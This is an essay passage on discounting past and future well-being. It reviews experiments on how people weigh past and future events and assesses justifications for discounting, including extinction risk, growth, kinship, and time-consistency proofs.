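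The worry is justified if escape would mean an endless future. Without discounting, endless good life has infinite value, and so does any nonzero chance of it. Beckstead and Thomas call reckless theories "infinity-obsessed" because they rank the tiniest chance of an infinite benefit above any certain finite one. Discounting only the future at 5% removes the temptation, because the endless life after the escape is then worth practically nothing. But the same rate would make us almost indifferent to whether humanity survived beyond the next thousand years, and extending it backwards would make the agent obsessed with the past instead.

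Without discounting, the less likely a finite benefit is, the larger it must be to justify pursuing it. Suppose the universe can support good life for another 100 trillion years. Giving all of that up for a one-in-a-billion chance of escape is worthwhile only if escape would lead to more than 10²³ years of equally good life. If the chance is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, escape would have to lead to more than 10¹¹⁴ years. If that much good life could never exist anywhere, the gamble isn't worth taking. But with a 5% discount rate extended backwards, the benefit can be ordinary. People had headaches 4,720 years ago, and a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of preventing one of them would be worth as much as preventing a similar headache today for certain.

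Unlimited expected value therefore causes part of the problem, and someone who gives up discounting still has to answer Pascal's mugger. But a better theory of tiny probabilities wouldn't correct the weights that discounting gives to past lives. If we had a time machine and were practically certain of saving Bruno, a 5% discount rate would still imply that we should save him rather than a billion people alive in 2026.

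## How people in fact weigh past and future events

Presumably, hardly anyone would let a billion people burn to save Bruno. Psychologists and economists have studied less dramatic trades by asking people to choose between sums of money at different dates, to put a price on work, and to compare programmes that save lives now or later. If people's valuations were exponential, each further year of delay would reduce an event's weight by the same percentage, and a past event would weigh more the longer ago it happened.

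### Looking ahead

In the usual experiment, a researcher offers people a smaller sum soon or a larger sum later, and varies the amounts and delays. People tend to be impatient when the smaller sum is available now and more patient when both sums are far off. The review *Intertemporal Choice* treats it as settled that the exponential model doesn't fit, and says researchers now ask which model best explains the departures from it.

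Many psychologists model discounting with a hyperbola, in which the weight after a delay t is 1/(1 + kt) and k sets how steeply it falls. Callender (2022), in *Is Discounting for Tense Rational?*, illustrates this with the chore of cleaning the gutters. If t is in days and k is 1, doing the job tomorrow seems half as bad as doing it today, so you put it off. For two neighbouring days a year from now, the difference is about 0.3%, and you hardly care which you choose. But when the year is up, doing the job tomorrow again seems half as bad as doing it today.

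Experiments with money are weak evidence of how people weigh well-being. Somebody who prefers $100 today to $110 in a month may need the cash or may not trust the researcher to pay. Cheung (2024) lists the choices researchers have to make when measuring time preference, including whether to use real rewards, which delays to offer, and whether to correct for the possibility that a second $100 is worth less to someone than the first.

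Callender adds that most experimenters question people only once. Someone who treats a month's delay this year differently from one next year may care about particular dates, and may never change their mind. The few researchers who gave people the choices at two different times found that many answers depended on the calendar date.

### Money you might have had

Researchers have also asked people to choose between sums they might have received in the past. According to *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders*, people value such sums less the longer ago they would have received them, and the decline is roughly hyperbolic. People who discount the future steeply also tend to discount the past steeply, and smokers discount both more steeply than non-smokers.

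In *Novel Models of Intertemporal Valuation*, Yi, Landes and Bickel (2009) examined how well equations that psychologists use for fading memories describe the way past and future outcomes lose value with distance in time. A good fit would be evidence about the shape of the curve, but it couldn't show that forgetting causes the fall, or that a forgotten pleasure was worth less at the time.

These results are the opposite of what an exponential rule extended backwards implies. They are more striking because the choices were about money. Someone who received $20 ten years ago could have invested it, which is a good reason to prefer the older payment, but people still preferred the recent one.

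Kvam, Baldwin and Westgate (2022), in *Cognitive Mechanisms Underlying Subjective Value of Past and Future Events*, compared how people value past and future sums of money. They analysed the answers of 67 people recruited online, whose average age was 27. Each made 224 hypothetical choices. In 64 of these, they chose between the same sum at the same distance in the past and in the future, such as $35 received 21 days ago or $35 to come in 21 days. The sums ranged from $11 to $1 million and the distances from a week to two years. For the past sums, participants had to imagine that they had been free to spend or save the money ever since.

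Across all choices between a past and a future sum, people took the future one 59% of the time. In the matched pairs, this preference was strongest for large sums and short distances in time. When the sum was $10,000 and the distance was a week, 30% chose the past, compared with 54% when the sum was $11 and the distance was two years. Kvam and colleagues call the latter result a reversal of the usual preference.

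The reversal is slight. A majority chose the past in only seven of the 64 pairs, all of them for $11 or $20, and the largest such majority was about 36 of 67 people. If everyone had tossed a coin, at least that many would have chosen the past nearly a third of the time. The fitted trend across all the pairs is better supported, but it still predicts that about 52% would choose the future for $11 at two years. A cautious reading is that the preference for the future fades towards indifference when the sums are small and distant in time.

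Most people could prefer past money to future money at long distances because the value of past money falls more slowly with distance, even if it never rises. When Kvam and colleagues offered people two past sums, the more distant of which was generally larger, they chose the more recent one 54.5% of the time. Only one participant chose the more distant sum in over 90% of these choices. None of the studies described here found that a typical person gives events more weight the longer ago they happened.

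People may not reach these answers by weighting amounts at all. If they used a hyperbolic or exponential rule, with one rate for the past and another for the future, they would prefer whichever direction has the lower rate, whatever the sums and distances. Kvam and colleagues got a better fit from a model in which people compare the two sums and the two distances separately, then trade one difference against the other. In this model, a delay subtracts from an option's appeal. If people choose this way, any formula that multiplies each amount by a weight misdescribes them. But 67 people choosing between imaginary sums of money are weak evidence for such a broad conclusion.

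### Work done and work to do

The best-known evidence that people value future events more than past ones comes from Caruso, Gilbert and Wilson's *A Wrinkle in Time* (2008), which asked people how much they should receive for five hours of data entry. Those who imagined doing the work in the future wanted about twice as much as those who imagined having already done it. In other scenarios, people chose a more expensive wine for a friend if they were going to use the friend's holiday home than if they had already used it, and awarded more money to the victim of a drunk driver if her suffering was still to come.

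These differences appeared when each participant saw only one version. When the same people answered both the past and future versions, the difference disappeared. Caruso, Gilbert and Wilson took this as a sign that participants thought it irrational to ask for more just because the work was in the future.

But the original difference may not be real. El Habibi, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Replication*, closely repeated two of the 2008 experiments and found no such effect in either. They also failed to reproduce a related finding about moral judgments. FORRT's *A Wrinkle in Time*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records no other attempt. Kvam and colleagues suggest that the effect exists but cancels out or reverses with some sums and distances. That is possible, but a reversal as weak as theirs can't be much of the explanation.

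Eugene Caruso, who led the 2008 study, later worked with the philosophers Latham and Miller on *Is Future Bias just a Manifestation of the Temporal Value Asymmetry?*, which also concludes that the effect is less robust than researchers had thought.

Studies of emotion have replicated somewhat better. Older experiments found that people feel stronger emotions when they look ahead to an event than when they look back on it. Chin and Feldman repeated them in 2025, and FORRT's *Looking forward, looking back* records a mixed outcome. The difference appeared clearly when women thought about their next or last period, but only partly for Thanksgiving and holidays. Stronger feelings about a coming event needn't mean that someone judges it more important, since people can dread an injection they know to be trivial.

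### The operation you can't remember

In Parfit's most famous example about time, you wake up in hospital with no memory of the previous day. A nurse tells you that you either had ten hours of agonising surgery yesterday or will have one hour of it later today. She goes to find out which. Parfit thought most of us would hope we had already had the ten hours, because the pain would be over.

Future bias means caring more about one's future experiences than about equal ones in one's past. Derek Parfit imagined a patient who can't remember whether he had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday or will have one hour of it later today. Parfit thought most of us would hope for the ten hours yesterday. An exponential discounter with a rate of 5% a year would hope for the single hour, since yesterday's pain would count about 1.0001 times as much as today's. Someone who weighted all times equally would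 also hope for the single hour. If Parfit is right about us, the example is evidence against equal weights as well as exponential ones.

Later experiments have mostly confirmed the bias when the past and future amounts are equal. Caruso, Latham and Miller list studies that found it for meals, the side effects of medicine, and tastes and smells. Researchers also found it for receiving a community award and the release of embarrassing photographs, although philosophers had predicted it would apply only to pleasure and pain.

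The ten-to-one version has weaker support. Callender cites Lee and colleagues (2020), who found the preference weaker than philosophers often assume. In their study, adults and children over seven usually abandoned it when more of the pain or pleasure was in the past than in the future.

Someone might prefer a future pleasure to a past one because it brings more enjoyment in total. A future pleasure offers anticipation, the experience itself and the memory, while a past one offers only the memory. *Memory, Anticipation, and Future Bias* reports that several researchers now doubt whether these preferences are about time at all.

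Another explanation is that we stop caring about past pain because we can do nothing about it. Latham, Miller, Norton and Tarsney (2020) tested this by asking people to imagine that they could affect their own past experiences, and found considerably less future bias. People's indifference to the past may partly reflect their belief that they can't change it, so we shouldn't assume they would stay indifferent in the time-travel cases. They might weigh the past and future more equally, but nothing in the result suggests that they would care more about 1600 than about 1900.

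### Other people's suffering and other people's lives

Parfit thought that future bias largely disappears when someone else is suffering. Suppose you live abroad and hear that your mother is ill and will suffer for months before she dies. The next day you learn that the news was out of date and that she has already suffered and died. You would be greatly relieved if the pain had been your own, but Parfit didn't think you would be much relieved that hers was over.

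In *Rationality and Time Bias*, Podgorski (2025) accepts that people's time biases about themselves differ from their biases about others, so he limits his discussion to a person's own pleasures and pains. The difference is less clear-cut than Parfit's example suggests, because Greene, Latham, Miller and Norton found that people were not always neutral about when things happened to someone else. The bias they did find favoured the future, so it doesn't support discounting.

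To learn how people weigh events that happen to others, economists have mainly asked them to compare deaths at different dates. In *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994) surveyed about 3,000 American households and asked them to choose between a government programme that would save some people now and one that would save more people later. The median respondent considered saving one person today as good as saving six people in 25 years or 45 in 100 years.

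These answers show heavy discounting, but at a falling rate. The figure for 25 years corresponds to about 7.4% a year, and the figure for 100 years to about 3.9%. If people had applied the 25-year rate throughout, they would have valued saving one person today as much as saving 6⁴, or 1,296, people in a century.

Respondents may also have doubted that a government programme would save anyone in 100 years, or expected medicine to save those people anyway. Someone with either belief could choose the earlier programme without thinking that later lives matter less.

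In *Measuring Intergenerational Time Preference* (2003), Shane Frederick tested how much the result depended on the question. He asked about present and future lives in several ways and got very different answers. When he asked people to compare one death from pollution next year with one in 100 years, most said the two were equally bad. That question leaves much less doubt about whether the later victim dies, and it invites people to judge the deaths instead of picking a policy.

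The two surveys can't both have measured a single discount rate that people hold. Frederick's result doesn't prove that people would spend as much to prevent the later death, since respondents could call the deaths "equally bad" without having to spend anything. But an official who wanted to discount future deaths because the public does would first have to explain why one form of the question is more trustworthy than the other.

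### Would it be rational to discount the past?

Callender evaluates discounting the past by time consistency, the standard that economists apply to discounting the future. Time consistency rules out reversing a preference merely because time has passed, and exponential discounting meets this standard.

An exponential curve extended into the past is also time-consistent, but it gives events more weight the longer ago they happened. Callender calls this past inflation and says that it is more or less the opposite of what people do. If events instead get less weight the further they are from the present, in either direction, a person's rankings of them change as time passes. Callender concludes that nobody can discount the past in a time-consistent way, which fits Caplin and Leahy's result about regret.

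An economist who applied the standard strictly would have to call nearly everyone irrational for being glad that an operation is over. Callender doesn't go that far, because his conclusion is conditional and he leaves open whether we should accept the standard. The usual argument for it is that other people can exploit someone whose rankings shift. This argument looks weak for past events, since no trade can change them.

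Callender points out that if you care less about work once you have done it, a customer may be able to bargain down your price afterwards. He also mentions an argument by the philosopher Tom Dougherty, who combined future bias with a dislike of risk. In a version with simple numbers, a hospital tosses a coin to decide whether you will have ten hours of painful surgery on Tuesday or six hours on Thursday. It doesn't tell you the result, and a drug will remove any memory of Tuesday.

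1. On Monday, a nurse offers to take an hour off the Tuesday operation if you accept 61 extra minutes in the Thursday one. You now face either 9 hours or 7 hours and 1 minute. You dislike risk enough to accept the extra minute for the sake of the narrower range.
2. On Wednesday, she offers a second trade. If you have already had your operation, you will have 61 minutes of surgery on Thursday, and if you haven't, Thursday's operation will be an hour shorter. You ignore past pain, so you see either nothing ahead or 7 hours and 1 minute. The trade changes this to 61 minutes or 6 hours and 1 minute, and you accept again.
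3. You end up with 10 hours and 1 minute if the operation was on Tuesday, and 6 hours and 1 minute if it is on Thursday. Either way, you suffer a minute longer than if you had refused both trades.

Someone who gave past pain its full weight would have refused the second trade, because for them it widens the range. Caruso, Latham and Miller report that about a quarter of people are both future-biased and averse to risk, and that these people do make series of choices that leave them worse off at some time and better off at none. This is a real drawback of future bias. But they could avoid it by giving up their aversion to risk instead, so the example doesn't show which of the two attitudes is the mistake.

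### What people choose and what they endorse

A survey can record a preference that the person would disown after thinking about it, just as a smoker may choose a cigarette every evening and wish to want it less. The 2008 experiments may have recorded such a preference, since people who saw the past and future versions side by side no longer treated the date as a reason to pay more. Frederick's question about two deaths also put the dates side by side, and most people gave the deaths equal importance.

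A less interesting explanation for both results is that people like to look consistent in front of a researcher. If the 2008 difference between groups was a fluke, as the failed replications suggest, there was no real difference for reflection to remove.

Podgorski leaves surveys out of his assessment because the fact that people have a bias doesn't settle whether they should. But he allows that we might presume a very widespread attitude is rational until someone shows otherwise. He also finds most of the other arguments on both sides weak, and says that people's direct reactions to cases may therefore be the best evidence available. If so, it matters a lot whether those reactions last after people think about them.

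The claim that exponential discounting misstates human values could mean that it fails to predict what people choose. Experiments support this well for the future. They also support it for the past, but there are fewer studies, and most use hypothetical money. A defender could reply that the rule is meant to correct people's inconsistent choices, so it needn't match them. But then the defender can't cite ordinary impatience as evidence for discounting well-being at 3% or 5%, because that impatience is part of what the rule is supposed to correct.

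The charge could also mean that people would reject the rule's implications on reflection. The experiments hardly test this more serious charge. They don't show that people would endorse equal weights, and many of us still hope for the ten hours yesterday however long we think about it. None of the researchers described here asked anyone to weigh a death in 1600 against deaths today. For now, the claim that people would refuse to trade a billion lives for Bruno's rests on how readers react to seeing the calculation.

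## Reasons given for discounting, and the weights each one supports

Surveys can't show that later people matter less, but some writers argue that a government should discount anyway if most of its voters want it to. Parfit calls this the Argument from Democracy. Its supporters say a government that overruled its voters on this would be paternalistic or authoritarian.

Parfit replies by separating two questions: whether a community may care less about the later effects of its policies, and whether the government should overrule the community if most of its members think this is permissible. A belief in democracy settles only the second. If most voters wanted an aggressive war and cared nothing about the innocent foreigners it would kill, a democrat might think that the government had to obey the voters and still think they were wrong not to care. Cowen and Parfit give the same reply in their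 1992 paper.

This argument supports whatever weights voters want, and these needn't be exponential. In Cropper's survey the discount rate fell as the delay grew, and in the studies of past money people generally gave less weight to older sums. The weights also depend on who gets to vote. A decision about nuclear waste may kill people in 2326, who can't vote on it now but would presumably oppose giving their deaths less weight.

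### Harms that may never happen

Parfit accepts giving a harm less weight because it is less likely, which he calls a probabilistic discount rate. The hope of a cure for radiation sickness, for example, would justify such a rate. A rate based on time hides the difference between a harm being less likely and mattering less. It can also give the wrong answer, because many predictions are more likely to be true the further ahead they apply.

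Suppose a waste container has a 0.1% chance of cracking each year and, once it cracks, poisons a river permanently. The chance that the river is poisonous is about 10% in year 100 and 63% in year 1,000. Weighting the harm by its probability therefore gives the harm in year 1,000 more than six times the weight of the harm in year 100, whereas any constant positive discount rate gives the later harm less weight.

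Human extinction comes closest to justifying a constant rate, since it would prevent every later benefit at once. Let hₜ be the chance of extinction in year t, if humanity has lasted until then. The chance that humanity survives year t is

(1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₜ)

If the risk of extinction is h every year, the chance of surviving to year t is (1 − h)ᵗ, an exponential curve with a discount factor of 1 − h. In *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?*, Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2018) recommend weighting each generation's welfare by this chance. They call the rule extinction discounting and credit the economist James Mirrlees with first stating it clearly, in 1967. Under this rule, everyone who comes to exist counts equally, and a later generation gets less weight only because it is less likely to exist.

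The risk of extinction would justify a discount rate of 5% only if we thought humanity had just a 0.6% chance of lasting another century. Mintz-Woo includes the risk of other unforeseen events too, and also expects the resulting rates to be lower than the ones economists infer from behaviour.

There is little reason to expect the risk to stay constant, either. Suppose it is 0.1% a year for the next 200 years, then falls to 0.001% a year because people have learned to control their most dangerous weapons. A year 10,000 years from now would then have a weight of about 0.74, compared with 0.000045 if the risk stayed at 0.1%.

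People can also change these weights by making extinction less likely. If the yearly risk is constant, eliminating it for one year adds exactly one year to the expected length of human history, whether the risk is 0.1% or 5%. Someone who discounts only for extinction should therefore value a year free of extinction risk as much as an extra year of well-being for everyone.

If the risk of extinction is high enough, one headache now can still outweigh lifetimes of agony for 60,000 people in 2,500 years. At a risk of 1% a year, humanity would have about one chance in 80 billion of lasting that long. The agony would almost certainly never happen, so ignoring it seems much less callous.

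Risk gives the past no extra weight. At an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, somebody in 1600 would have given humanity about a 65% chance of lasting until 2026. We now know that humanity lasted and that Bruno was burned, so both years get full weight. Extending the discount curve backwards would give his death a weight of 1.53, as if it were 153% certain. If we aren't sure that a past event happened, such as a massacre known only from legend, its weight is less than one. An adviser in 1600 and a judge in 2026 would still use different weights, but only because the judge knows that humanity lasted and the adviser couldn't have known.

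### Richer and poorer people

If later people will be richer, we have a good reason to give less weight to the goods we leave them. With no pure time preference, the Ramsey rule reduces to ηg. If people at some date consume c times as much as we do, a little more consumption for them has a weight of 1/c^η. If η is 1.5 and consumption per head grows by 2% a year, people in a century will consume about seven times as much as we do, and a unit of goods for them will have a weight of about 0.05.

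If people in some past century consumed a twentieth of what we do, a unit of goods was worth 20 to the power of 1.5, or about 89 times as much to them as to us. That is far short of Yudkowsky's 1.2 billion. To reach his figure with the same η of 1.5, they would have had to live on about a millionth of what we consume. Extrapolating 2% growth back to 1600 doesn't work either, because people then would have had about a 4,600th of our consumption and would have starved. Consumption per head grew very slowly for most of history, so its curve flattens out as we go further back.

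This weight applies only to goods. A blanket might have done 89 times as much good in a freezing cottage in 1600 as in an average home today, but the hermit's headache hurt as much as ours do. The weight also depends on poverty rather than date. Someone living on a twentieth of the average in 2026 gets the same weight of 89, so it gives no reason to favor people in the past over equally poor people today.

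Chichilnisky and colleagues point out that the weight on future goods can also be greater than one. If climate change left our descendants with half our consumption, extra goods would be worth 2.8 times as much to them as to us when η is 1.5. Our choices help determine how rich they will be, so economists can't settle on a discount rate first and then use it to choose a climate policy.

Parfit mentions another argument from growth, which does apply to well-being: the same benefit may matter less morally when it goes to someone who is better off. This could reduce the weight of our successors' well-being and increase that of our ancestors'. But someone who suffers a lifetime of agony in 4526 will be one of the worst-off people who ever lived, however rich everybody else is. Giving priority to the worse off would therefore strengthen that person's claim against the claim of someone with one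 headache today.

### Money set aside for later harms

An early benefit can be worth more than a later one because we can invest it. Parfit applies this idea to a policy that may cause genetic deformities. Suppose $100,000 would adequately compensate an affected child and investments earn 5% a year. We would then have to set aside about $95,000 now to compensate a child born next year, but only $760 for a child born in a hundred years.

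We have less reason to worry about the later child, but only because compensating that child would cost us less. The deformity is just as bad, and the reason disappears if nobody is going to pay. For example, doctors might be unable to tell which deformities the policy caused. An official who has already turned the argument into a 5% discount rate may miss this and go on counting the later deformity for less than a hundredth as much as the earlier one.

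The argument doesn't apply to benefits that people can't reinvest. Parfit's example is an airport that would destroy beautiful countryside. Nobody can invest this year's enjoyment of a view and get more enjoyment in 2126, so the return on investments is no reason to give less weight to the enjoyment of people in 2126. For benefits like this, the argument supports a weight of one in every year.

Investment returns justify giving extra weight to past money, but not to past well-being. A dollar invested at 5% in 1926 would have grown to about $131 by 2026, but the badness of a toothache in 1926 has not grown since. We also can't go back and set up a cheap fund to compensate the person who had it.

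### Children, grandchildren and strangers

Most people think it is permissible to care more about our children than about strangers, and a little less about our grandchildren than about our children. Mogensen argues that this can justify a positive rate of pure time preference, an idea he calls discounting for kinship. Critics often say that discounting treats later people as morally inferior. Mogensen replies that he cares more about his wife than about anyone else, without thinking that other people have lower moral status or that everyone should care most about her.

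Parfit thought that a rate of this kind should level off among distant descendants, and Mogensen agrees. Kinship adds a bonus to the concern we owe everyone. As the bonus shrinks, a descendant's weight falls towards that of a stranger, but never below it. Suppose that we value one of ourselves as much as 500 strangers, and that the extra 499 halves with each generation. If a stranger has a weight of 1, a descendant n generations later has a weight of

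1 + 499/2ⁿ

Dividing by 500 gives one of us a weight of 1, as in an ordinary discounted sum:

| Generations from now | Weight from kinship | Weight that halves each generation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.501 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.033 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 0.0030 | 0.0010 |
| 20 | 0.0020 | 0.00000095 |

The two columns are close for about 150 years. Then the kinship weight levels off at 1/500, while the exponential weight continues towards zero.

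Mogensen uses living strangers to test how low the weight may go. A rate of 1.5% over 500 years would make one of us count as much as 1,710 descendants. Since descendants shouldn't count for less than strangers, we would also have to value one of us as much as 1,710 strangers alive today, which he finds excessive. He suggests that the weight should never fall below about 1/500. With that floor, one headache now could never outweigh a lifetime of agony. (He accepts that a very large future population could still require great sacrifices from us.)

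He also thinks that much of this favouritism is optional. Parents may buy their child an expensive present instead of buying a cheap one and giving the difference to children in extreme poverty, but they don't have to. In his view, morality requires some partiality towards closer relatives, but much less than it permits. Kinship is therefore a better reason to permit a government to discount than to require it.

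Kinship gives us no reason to discount people who aren't related to us. Rich countries can spend money on helping poor countries today or on protecting them from future climate change. A Dane with no relatives in Bangladesh is no more closely related to people living there in 2026 than to people living there in 2126, so the discount rate between the two groups should be zero.

Mogensen tries to avoid this problem by asking what everyone now alive should do together. In his example, three people are drowning: Hiroko's son, Nadezhda's daughter, and a stranger to both families. The two mothers can save exactly two people, but only by working together. Considering only her own ties, neither mother has a reason to prefer saving the other's child to saving the stranger. Yet together they have most reason to save both children. Similarly, everyone now alive may have a shared reason to care more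 about the next generation, their children, than about later generations.

Mogensen leaves open how individual people's reasons combine into shared ones, and the answer could remove the discount entirely. A child has two parents, a grandchild has four grandparents, and a descendant ten generations away may have 1,024 ancestors among us. If a descendant's tie to each ancestor halves in strength with every generation while the number of ancestors doubles, the total strength of the ties stays the same. A defender of the shared discount has to explain why the number of ties shouldn't count when their strength does.

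Kinship is a reason to give less weight to more distant ancestors. We may care more about our grandparents than about our great-grandparents. Even our direct ancestors in 1600, about fourteen generations back, count for hardly more than strangers. Most of us have no special tie to Bruno, so he gets the same weight as any other stranger.

### Two missiles in a bunker

Kinship makes time matter only because later descendants are usually more distant relatives. In *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, Lloyd (2021) defends the bolder view that being closer to someone in time always strengthens certain duties to them, including the duty to save them. He calls this view Robust Temporalism.

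Lloyd's main example is a person trapped in a bunker with two missiles, who can disarm only one. The first will fire in five days and kill all 5,000 people in one town. The second will fire in seventy years and kill all 6,000 people then living in another town. Lloyd reports that many people he has asked think it right to disarm the first.

A discount rate of only 0.26% a year gives 6,000 deaths in seventy years the same weight as 5,000 now, so this answer doesn't require a rate near 3% or 5%. People may also give this answer because they doubt the story. Anyone who sees more than a one-in-six chance that somebody will disarm the second missile or evacuate the town expects fewer than 5,000 deaths there. The example rules out both possibilities, but people may not manage to set their doubts aside.

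Lloyd also thinks Frederick's survey supports him more than it seems to, because someone who calls an early and a late death equally bad may still feel a stronger duty to prevent the early one. Frederick asked how many lives a programme would have to save 100 years from now to match one that saved 100 lives this year. The median answer was 324, which implies a discount rate of about 1.2% a year. However, Frederick warned that asking the question might itself suggest to people that they should discount future lives.

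To explain why closeness in time could matter, Lloyd defines a person's region of moral concern as everything the person could still affect at a given moment. The person in the bunker and the people of the first town have nearly the same region. They may all have duties concerning the next seventy years, which will be over by the time the second missile fires. Lloyd thinks sharing these duties can create a special obligation, much as friendship does.

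Only people who can have duties share such a burden. Lloyd accepts that his argument therefore gives no extra weight to beings without moral agency, which presumably include babies. But if both towns contained only babies, people who wanted to save the first town would probably still want to, so shared burdens don't seem to explain their reaction.

The argument is stronger on the comparison between time and space. Parfit says nobody would discount the effects of our acts by a percentage per yard, and asks why we should treat years differently. Lloyd replies that if we can rescue two people at the same future moment, we can now affect everything that either of them could affect from then on. The region we share with each person is therefore equally large, however far apart they are, so we have no reason to favour the nearer one.

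Lloyd doesn't think any of this supports an exponential curve, under which one life today would outweigh a billion lives far enough in the future. He argues that the weight must level off above zero, because we also have a general duty to save people we have no special tie to.

Where the weight levels off could affect what we should do now. Lloyd considers a $3,500 donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, which would save about one life. On the most favourable estimate he cites, spending the same money to reduce the risk of extinction from biotechnology would add about 500 future lives in expectation. He thinks the weight may well level off far enough below 1/500 for the malaria donation to be better. At the limit of 1/500 that Mogensen suggests, the two donations would be about equally good.

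The past lies outside everyone's region of moral concern. Lloyd gives the example of the Second World War, which none of us can have a duty to prevent because none of us can affect it. He doesn't discuss what duties we would have if a time machine let us affect the past. But if closeness in time strengthens a duty, we would then have a weaker duty to save someone in 1600 than someone in 1900.

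## Time consistency and infinite sums as arguments for the exponential form

Kinship and shared duties both lead to weights that level off above zero, and the risk of extinction supports a constant rate only if that risk never changes. Defenders of the exponential curve also have two formal arguments that don't depend on any claim about later people. They argue that anyone who discounts along a different curve will abandon their own plans, and that we can't compare endless futures unless we discount them.

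Yudkowsky accepted the time-consistency argument even while arguing against discounting. In his 2008 post, *Against Discount Rates*, he warned that any non-exponential discount curve will force you to "wage war against your future selves". He imagined someone who pays a dollar in 2008 to ensure getting option A in 2011 rather than option B in 2010, then pays another dollar in 2009 to get B after all.

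### A plan that doesn't last

Hyperbolic weights can produce exactly this change of mind. Suppose B gives you 70 units of well-being in 2010, A gives you 100 units in 2011, and a year that is t years away has a weight of 1/(1 + t). The scores change as time passes:

| Year of judging | B: 70 units in 2010 | A: 100 units in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 23.3 | 25.0 |
| 2009 | 35.0 | 33.3 |
| 2010 | 70.0 | 50.0 |

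You prefer A in 2008 and B from 2009 onwards. If you would have got B by doing nothing, you have paid two dollars to get B anyway. With exponential weights, your ranking would never change, just as the hospital's ranking of its two programmes never changed.

Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that does much worse. At each step it can take a reward or wait, and the reward grows from 1/2 to 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on. The agent gives full weight to the current step and the next one, and none to later steps. At the first step it plans to wait once and take 2/3. At the second step, waiting once more would give it 3/4, so it waits again. It keeps waiting forever and never gets a reward. An exponential discounter with a factor of 0.95 would take 4/5 at the fourth step.

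Your ranking of A and B flipped because the ratio between the two years' weights changed. In 2008, the year 2011 had three quarters of the weight of 2010, but in 2009 it had only two thirds. B gives 70% as much as A, and 70% lies between those two ratios. Strotz showed that every delay-based curve except the exponential allows such a reversal somewhere. He treated time as continuous, but for whole years the proof takes a few lines. Let f(k) be the weight of a year k years away, with f(0) = 1.

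1. Judging now, you give the year k + 1 years away f(k + 1)/f(k) times the weight of the year before it.
2. When a year has passed, the same two years are k and k − 1 years away, so the ratio is f(k)/f(k − 1).
3. If the two ratios differ, some pair of amounts will change places, as 70 and 100 did. If you never reverse a ranking, the ratios must be equal.
4. Repeating this all the way down to the present, every ratio equals f(1)/f(0), which is f(1). If we call that number d, then f(2) = d², f(3) = d³ and f(k) = dᵏ.

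The proof doesn't require d to be less than 1. Someone who gives every year equal weight never reverses a ranking, and neither does someone who discounts at 50% a year. Time consistency is therefore no reason to prefer a rate of 5% to a rate of zero.

### Weights fixed to the calendar

The second step of the proof works only if the weights depend on delay alone. Suppose we keep the same hyperbola but always count t from 2008, whatever year it is now. The weights of 2010 and 2011 then stay at 1/3 and 1/4, so A leads B by 25 to 23.3 in 2008, 2009 and 2010, and you prefer A throughout.

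Rasmusen (2008), in *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting*, argues that economists often blame the shape of the curve for a problem that comes from measuring time from a moving present. He imagines discounting his eight-year-old daughter's consumption at 10% a year until 2015 and at 5% after that, because he expects her to become more patient. This plan is consistent as long as the change stays in 2015. It becomes inconsistent if he starts afresh each year and applies 10% to whichever seven years come next. (Confusingly, Rasmusen calls all date-based discounting "exponential", even when the curve is a hyperbola.)

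Lattimore and Hutter prove a general rule for agents that can have a different list of weights at every age. Such an agent is time-consistent if and only if each list is a multiple of the first one, from the agent's current age onwards. An agent can therefore be consistent with any list of weights for calendar dates, as long as it keeps to that list. In one of their examples, year t has a weight of 1/tᵝ, where β is greater than 1 and t is counted from the agent's first year. This agent is time-consistent, but it grows more patient with age. If β is 2, it gives the next year about 17% less weight than the current one when it is ten years old, and only 2% less when it is a hundred.

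Another of their consistent lists gives full weight to every year before a fixed date and none to any year after it. Yudkowsky's planner with no objection to blowing up the galaxy in year 1,001 can therefore be time-consistent. A planner whose thousand-year horizon moved forward with the present would be inconsistent but, in this case, far less dangerous, because a year later year 1,001 would fall within its horizon and it would try to prevent the explosion.

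A commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that an agent able to rewrite itself would choose to tie its weights to fixed dates. In the commenter's example, the agent gives full weight to the coming year, half weight to the next 99 years and none to anything later. It would want its later selves to keep the weights it currently gives each date, so it would replace "now" in its formula with the date of the rewrite. Its preferences would then be consistent over time, even though its weights would still fall in two steps rather than exponentially.

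The obvious objection to date-based weights is that nothing is special about 2008. That may be a good objection, but it concerns fairness between dates, not whether people keep to their plans.

### Selves who disagree

Even if someone's weights are inconsistent, they won't necessarily pay both dollars. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory, replied to Yudkowsky that "time-inconsistent goals" are just different goals. You and your future self don't have to fight over them, just as two people with different tastes don't have to fight. You can bargain with your future self, or make a commitment that someone else will enforce.

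He also pointed out that a person who sees the reversal coming wouldn't pay in 2008, because their 2009 self would undo the choice. The person then gets B without spending anything. Wei Dai thought that some less conventional theories of choice might give the earlier self a little bargaining power, but he doubted that both selves would ever pay.

If the choice between A and B becomes final in 2009, your 2008 and 2009 selves could make a bargain that suits both. In 2008 you could give up 1 unit of well-being to produce 1.8 units in 2009. You wouldn't normally do this, because at half weight those 1.8 units are worth only 0.9 to you. But your 2009 self could agree to stay with A in return. Your 2008 self would then lose 0.1 on the investment and gain 1.7 from getting A, while your 2009 self would gain 1.8 and give up 1.7.

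But your 2009 self has the 1.8 units whether or not it keeps its side of the bargain, so somebody has to enforce the agreement. A 2008 self who could arrange that could also impose A and offer nothing in return. Lattimore and Hutter mention a recovering alcoholic who pours the drink away in the morning, knowing it will be harder to resist in the evening. This is closer to coercion than to bargaining, though most people would consider it sensible.

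Lattimore and Hutter also prove two results that make inconsistency less alarming. An agent that knows its weights will change always has some plan that none of its later selves will want to depart from, given what the selves after them will do. Weights that are nearly consistent also lead to choices nearly as good as those from consistent weights. Inconsistency is a real drawback, but paying a dollar twice seems much less serious than letting one headache outweigh 60,000 lifetimes of agony.

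### Stationarity

In 1960 the economist Tjalling Koopmans derived discounting from a set of axioms, of which the most relevant here is stationarity. If you prefer one sequence of outcomes to another, you must still prefer it after the same outcome is added to the front of both and everything else moves later. For single outcomes, the ranking therefore depends on what they are and on the time between them, but not on how far away they both are.

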